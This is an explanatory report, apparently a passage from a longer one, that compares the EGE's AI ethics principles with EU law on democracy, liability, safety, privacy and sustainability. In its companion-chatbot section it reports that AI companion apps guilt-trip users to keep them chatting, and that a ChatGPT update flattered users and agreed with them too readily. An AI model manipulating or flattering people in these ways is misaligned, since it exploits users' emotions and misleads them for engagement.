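The EGE wanted key decisions on regulating AI to come from democratic debate and public engagement. It wanted people to be able to learn about new technologies and their ethical implications so that they could take part. It also held that technology should not undermine pluralism, meaning the coexistence of different values and ideas of a good life, and should support civic life where it can.

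After Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, the closest source is Article 10 of the same treaty, which bases the Union on representative democracy and gives every citizen the right to participate in its democratic life. Article 14 of the EU Charter, on education, is a looser match because it does not mention technology. The Charter's Article 11, on freedom of expression and information, is also a looser match than it seems, because it protects people against interference "by public authority", while the EGE left out those words and was worried about technologies that are largely in private hands.

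The EGE asked for public debate only on "key decisions" about AI. Leaving technical details to specialists helps answer the common objection that most people lack the time and expertise for such debate, but the details are hard to separate from the key decisions in practice. The elected European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, but European standards organisations are writing many of the practical details, with experts from industry doing much of the drafting. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. How much bias a system may show before it fails a test is partly a question of values, but few citizens will hear about the decision.

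### Political targeting

The EGE was concerned about micro-targeting, in which campaigns use personal data to send different messages to small groups of voters. It also mentioned "nudging" techniques that combine machine learning with behavioural science to steer people's choices for commercial or political purposes. Eight days after the statement, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political targeting.

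The EGE objects to technologies that influence political decisions and also infringe freedom of expression and information. Influence alone could not reasonably be banned, since all political campaigning is meant to influence people, but the EGE does not explain how to distinguish persuasion from infringement. Secrecy seems the most useful test, because voters and opponents need to see an argument, and know who is making it and to whom, before they can answer it.

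EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since 10 October 2025, broadly follow this idea. Political advertisements must carry a label and identify who paid for them, which election they concern and whether the advertiser used targeting. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the person, who explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions, even with consent.

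Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU instead of adapting to the rules. This removed much of the targeting that worried the EGE, but also a cheap way for new parties to reach voters. The rules do not cover unpaid posts that a platform's algorithm recommends. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok in favour of the leading candidate. It is unclear how many votes the campaign changed. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok that month under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections.

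The EGE's 2023 opinion, *Democracy in the Digital Age*, treated democracy as more than elections and gave more attention to the power of the companies that control online public spaces. The advertising rules are closer to the EGE's narrower concern in 2018, since they limit what campaigners do with data and leave the platforms in charge of what people see. From December 2027 the AI Act will also treat systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

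### The rule of law and accountability

Under the rule of law, public authorities must obey the law and independent courts can make them do so. The EGE regarded access to justice, redress and a fair trial as the framework for protecting human rights and enforcing any future rules on AI. It also asked governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable for damage that "autonomous" systems cause.

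Article 47 of the Charter is the closest source. It gives anyone whose rights under EU law are violated the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal and a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time. According to the official explanation, reproduced on the website Judging the Charter, this goes further than the European Convention on Human Rights because the remedy must come from a court. The article also provides for legal aid, which states should offer where people could not otherwise get an effective remedy, according to the explanation on the site of FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. Legal aid matters for AI because someone who challenges an algorithm may need a technical expert as well as a lawyer. Floridi and colleagues proposed cheaper routes, including an AI ombudsperson and a guided complaints process.

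However, courts do not always help. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check, and one of the algorithm's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised lawmakers and judges as well as officials. The government resigned the next month. Much of the harm came from human decisions, since officials demanded full repayment over small mistakes and the courts long accepted this. But the parents also had no way to find out why the authority had singled them out.

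Article 86 of the AI Act addresses that last problem by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. It is unclear how far they can rely on this right before December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

### Legal personality for robots

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons", with a legal duty to make good any damage they cause. The EGE did not discuss this proposal and cited the committee report behind it only in a footnote. But the proposal conflicts with the EGE's view that no form of responsibility can pass to machines.

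Companies are already liable without being conscious, so the better objection to electronic persons is financial. A robot could pay damages only from assets or insurance that its owner or manufacturer had funded. Making the robot liable would therefore not help the victim any further, and it might let the owner or manufacturer limit their losses to whatever they had set aside.

Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament had also suggested, solves the problem more simply. Floridi and colleagues also proposed it for some kinds of AI, partly because unreliable products would then cost more to insure and therefore more to buy. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

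### Who pays for damage

The Commission kept liability with people and companies. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into their own law. The AI liability directive would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* argues that the withdrawal makes it even more important that the other directive covers software and AI.

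That directive, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

Manufacturers, who now include developers of software and AI systems, are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult with software they cannot inspect. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the directive allows a court to presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons after the company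 has disclosed evidence, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Manufacturers also remain liable after the sale while they control the product, for instance if they fail to provide security updates.

The directive also makes it easier to find someone to sue. EUbusiness reports that a victim will always be able to claim compensation from a business in the EU, even if the product came from outside the EU through an online platform. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the businesses then divide the cost among themselves.

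Who pays for damage will still vary between countries, because member states can decide whether manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This matters for AI, which can fail in ways that its developers did not foresee. In June 2026 Covington compared the laws and bills of ten countries and found that nine, including Germany and the Netherlands, kept this defence, while Finland's bill did not. Supporters argue that without it, companies would hold back new products. But when a manufacturer uses the defence successfully, the injured person may have to bear the cost of the damage.

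The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so someone who loses a loan or a job because of a biased algorithm cannot claim under it. They have to use discrimination law, data protection law or their country's general rules on damages, which often require proof of fault. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove.

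## What do safety, privacy and sustainability require?

The EGE's last three principles concern harm to people's bodies and minds, their privacy and the environment. EU law is most detailed on privacy, although it lets companies use personal data in ways the EGE's wording would rule out. It requires much less of AI developers on emotional harm and energy use.

### Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity

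The seventh principle is meant to prevent accidents, and the EGE divides it into three forms of safety. External safety protects users and their surroundings. Internal robustness means that the system is reliable and can withstand attacks such as hacking. Emotional safety concerns how interacting with machines affects people, though the EGE doesn't define it further.

A care robot needs all three forms of safety. Van Est and Gerritsen describe Robear, a Japanese robot that can lift patients out of bed without a human carer. It must not drop anyone, and a hacker must not be able to take it over. The emotional risk is greater with robots that hold conversations. Van Est and Gerritsen warn that an elderly person might mistake one for a real person, such as a grandchild, and pay less attention to their family.

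The likely legal source is Article 3 of the European Union's Charter, which gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Its detailed rules cover medicine and biology, including informed consent and a ban on reproductive cloning. The right to mental integrity gives emotional safety some legal basis, but the article does not specify how much distress or dependence would violate that right.

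### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are probably the clearest test of emotional safety. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six popular apps replied when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps did not use these tactics at all, which shows that they are avoidable.

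The evidence on long-term harm is weaker. In another 2025 study, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. De Freitas and other colleagues have also found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least briefly.

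Some people benefit from emotional attachment to AI, so banning it would go too far. Rules against design features that exploit attachment are easier to justify, especially to protect the vulnerable people to whom the EGE wanted developers to pay special attention. Character.AI, a large companion service, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after families in the United States sued it over harm to their children.

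The AI Act has no rules specifically on emotional safety. Companion apps must disclose that they are artificial, but most of their users already know this, and the ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is involved. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority instead used privacy law to fine Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for having no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective age check. California has a more direct law, in force since January 2026. It requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

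### Testing before release

The EGE wanted developers to test all three forms of safety strictly before releasing a system. This works well for a robot arm, which engineers can test by having it lift a weight ten thousand times. Emotional effects are harder to test because they may take months to appear and differ between users.

Developers also have to know which problems to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in tests, but none of those used to approve it specifically measured flattery. Testing before release is still worthwhile, but developers also need to monitor their systems after release, which the EGE's principle does not mention.

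The AI Act requires both for high-risk systems, though not before December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have similar duties. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce serious risks to society, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both helpful and harmful ones. The EGE asked for special attention to the dual use and weaponisation of AI, for example in cybersecurity, finance, infrastructure and armed conflict.

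An AI program that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, says that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

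Strict testing does not solve this problem, because a system that is very good at finding flaws may be working as intended. A developer can restrict access to the system, monitor how people use it or train it to refuse some requests. Each measure also hinders legitimate security researchers, and none works well once anyone can download the model. The EGE did not say how to weigh these drawbacks. The AI Act leaves much of the decision to developers, and requires those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

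### Data protection and privacy

Under the eighth principle, AI systems must comply with data protection law and must not collect, spread or run on data without informed consent. The principle also includes a right to private life, which covers freedom from surveillance and from technologies that influence people's development and opinions, as well as the right to form relationships with other human beings.

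The closest sources are Article 7 of the Charter, which protects private and family life, home and communications, and Article 8, which protects personal data. Article 8 allows the use of data with the person's consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law".

Consent is only one of the six legal grounds the GDPR lists for using personal data. An organisation may also use the data to carry out a contract, obey a legal obligation, protect someone's life or perform a public task. The sixth ground, "legitimate interests", covers an organisation's own purposes unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them.

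Taken literally, the EGE's privacy principle would rule out many ordinary uses of AI. For example, a tax authority could not use a program to look for fraud unless the suspects agreed. The EGE may have been thinking mainly of companies that collect data online, for which requiring consent makes more sense, but it did not limit the principle to them.

Consent can also be a weak protection. Van Est and Gerritsen point to websites that shut out anyone who refuses tracking, and argue that people lose control over their data as more smart devices surround them. Someone who clicks "accept" forty times a week probably doesn't make an informed decision each time. The other grounds can protect people better, because the organisation has to justify what it does even if nobody complains.

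### Training AI on personal data

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which inevitably includes personal data. They cannot realistically ask everyone named in it for permission, so they usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that developers may do this if they pass a three-part test: they must have a lawful interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

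A company that relies on consent as its legal ground for using personal data cannot use the data of people who don't respond, while one that relies on legitimate interests can go ahead unless they object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had relied on legitimate interests and given users a chance to opt out. This opt-out approach is hard to reconcile with the EGE's principle, since someone who missed the notice did not give informed consent.

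The EU may soon write this practice into the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an article confirming that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. The article is in the data part of the Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. The member states at first rejected it in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later similar wording was back, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*.

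On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), their version, now called Article 88bis, would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests without asking for consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object whatever the legal ground.

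Health and other sensitive data would get a narrower exception. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as covering data that developers never wanted but cannot fully avoid, unlike the sensitive data that the AI Act lets them use deliberately to find bias. According to Cornelißen, a company that discovers such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties.

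The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even when the data come from people who have never been their customers or from posts that are decades old. This seems overstated if, as Cornelißen reports, Article 88bis refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, because that ground requires interests to be weighed. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards, since people can already object when a company relies on legitimate interests, and repeating this right in the new article gives them little extra protection.

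White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Cornelißen writes that part of the proposal survives in a separate article. Under that article, a company that receives pseudonymised data and cannot identify the people behind it would not have to treat the data as personal. It could then train AI on the data without consent or any other ground in the GDPR.

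None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission.

### The right to form relationships

The EGE's right to "establish and develop relationships with other human beings" uses the language of the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), investigators had searched a lawyer's office, and the German government argued that the right to private life did not cover business premises. The Court disagreed, partly because many people form most of their relationships at work.

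But the Court held only that private life includes this right "to a certain degree". The EGE left out that qualification, which also appears in an earlier case about abortion, *Bruggeman and Scheuten v Federal Republic of Germany* (1977). *Niemietz* was about protecting people from state intrusion. It did not give anyone a right to human company, so it offers only limited support to a patient who wants a nurse instead of a robot.

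### Two possible new rights

At the end of its principle on privacy, the EGE mentioned two rights that did not yet exist. Both come from a 2017 report by van Est and Gerritsen for the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch organisation that studies the effects of technology on society. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took up both ideas in Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), and the wording of the rights differs in all three documents.

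| Text | Observation and influence | Human contact |
|---|---|---|
| Van Est and Gerritsen | A right not to be "measured, analysed or coached" | A right to "meaningful human contact" |
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | The ability to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach" | The right of elderly and disabled people to choose a human being over a robot in their care |
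| EGE | A right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged" | A right to "meaningful human contact" |

The "coach" is an app or device that monitors a user's sleep or diet, for example, and advises the user how to improve it. Van Est and Gerritsen accept that coaches can help people take control of their lives, but warn that employers and developers may use them for their own ends.

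The assembly's version is the most practical because it gives people a choice. Someone with diabetes may want a device to measure their blood sugar all day, and someone trying to stop smoking may welcome a nudge. Van Est and Gerritsen also wanted people to decide whether to take part, although their name for the right does not make this clear. The EGE's list is longer and does not mention choice. It is also hard to see how anyone could avoid every nudge, since even the order of items on a menu affects what people pick.

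The assembly's version of the right to human contact is narrower but easier to apply. It specifies who has the right and in what setting, while "meaningful" contact could mean many things. Letting people choose also leaves room for useful robots. Van Est and Gerritsen cite studies of Paro, a robot seal used in nursing homes, which suggest that it improves residents' mood and encourages them to talk to one another. The main difficulty is cost, because a care home that has replaced its night staff with machines cannot offer a choice.

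The EGE wrote only that "consideration may be given" to the debate about the two rights. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, had already given the assembly a cautious reply. In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the Committee took note of the proposals without promising any new right, and referred the question of care for older people to its human rights committee.

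The EU has not adopted either right in general form, but parts of both exist. Under the GDPR, anyone can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people buying financial services online ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.

### Sustainability

The ninth principle, sustainability, requires AI to be in line with people's responsibility to preserve the basic conditions for life on Earth, human prosperity and a good environment for future generations. The EGE also wanted policies that ensure "the priority of environmental protection and sustainability".

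The closest source in the Charter is Article 37, which requires the EU to integrate a high level of environmental protection into its policies. *Article 37*, from Judging the Charter, reproduces the official explanation, which traces the article to three clauses in the Treaties. Article 3(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes sustainable development one of the Union's aims. In the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 11 requires all EU policies to take account of the environment, and Article 191 sets the goals of environmental policy. The Charter mentions future generations only in its preamble.

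Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Treaty clauses behind it are weaker than the EGE's principle. They require the EU to take the environment into account alongside other aims, such as economic growth, without giving it priority. They are also addressed to the EU as a policymaker, not to companies. A 2016 presentation for EUFJE, a forum of environmental judges, argues that Article 37 cannot mean more than those Treaty clauses. Boros and Koi (2025), in *Sustainability and Law*, conclude that the Charter "does little for sustainability".

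### What the principle asks of developers

The EGE set no limit on energy, water or emissions, and no method for measuring them. The principle also does not settle whether efficiency or total energy use counts. If a developer halves the energy its model needs to answer a question, and people then ask three times as many questions, the model is twice as efficient but total energy use rises by 50%.

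In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. The share also varies widely by location. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

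The usual reply is that AI can save more energy than it uses, for example by running power grids and factories more efficiently. The agency's analysis partly supports this. It estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy sector's total, more than it expected data centres to emit. But it also found that nothing guaranteed such wide use. A developer cannot fairly claim these savings for a model used mainly for other purposes, such as writing advertisements.

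The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and they may base estimates on the computing power used. They must give this information to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models are among the most powerful. The Act also provides for technical standards on saving energy and encourages voluntary codes of conduct, but it does not cap energy use.

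A separate EU law on energy efficiency requires operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their energy and water use each year. These reports cover whole buildings, so they do not show how much energy any one AI model used. A customer comparing the energy use of two models has to rely on what the developers choose to publish.
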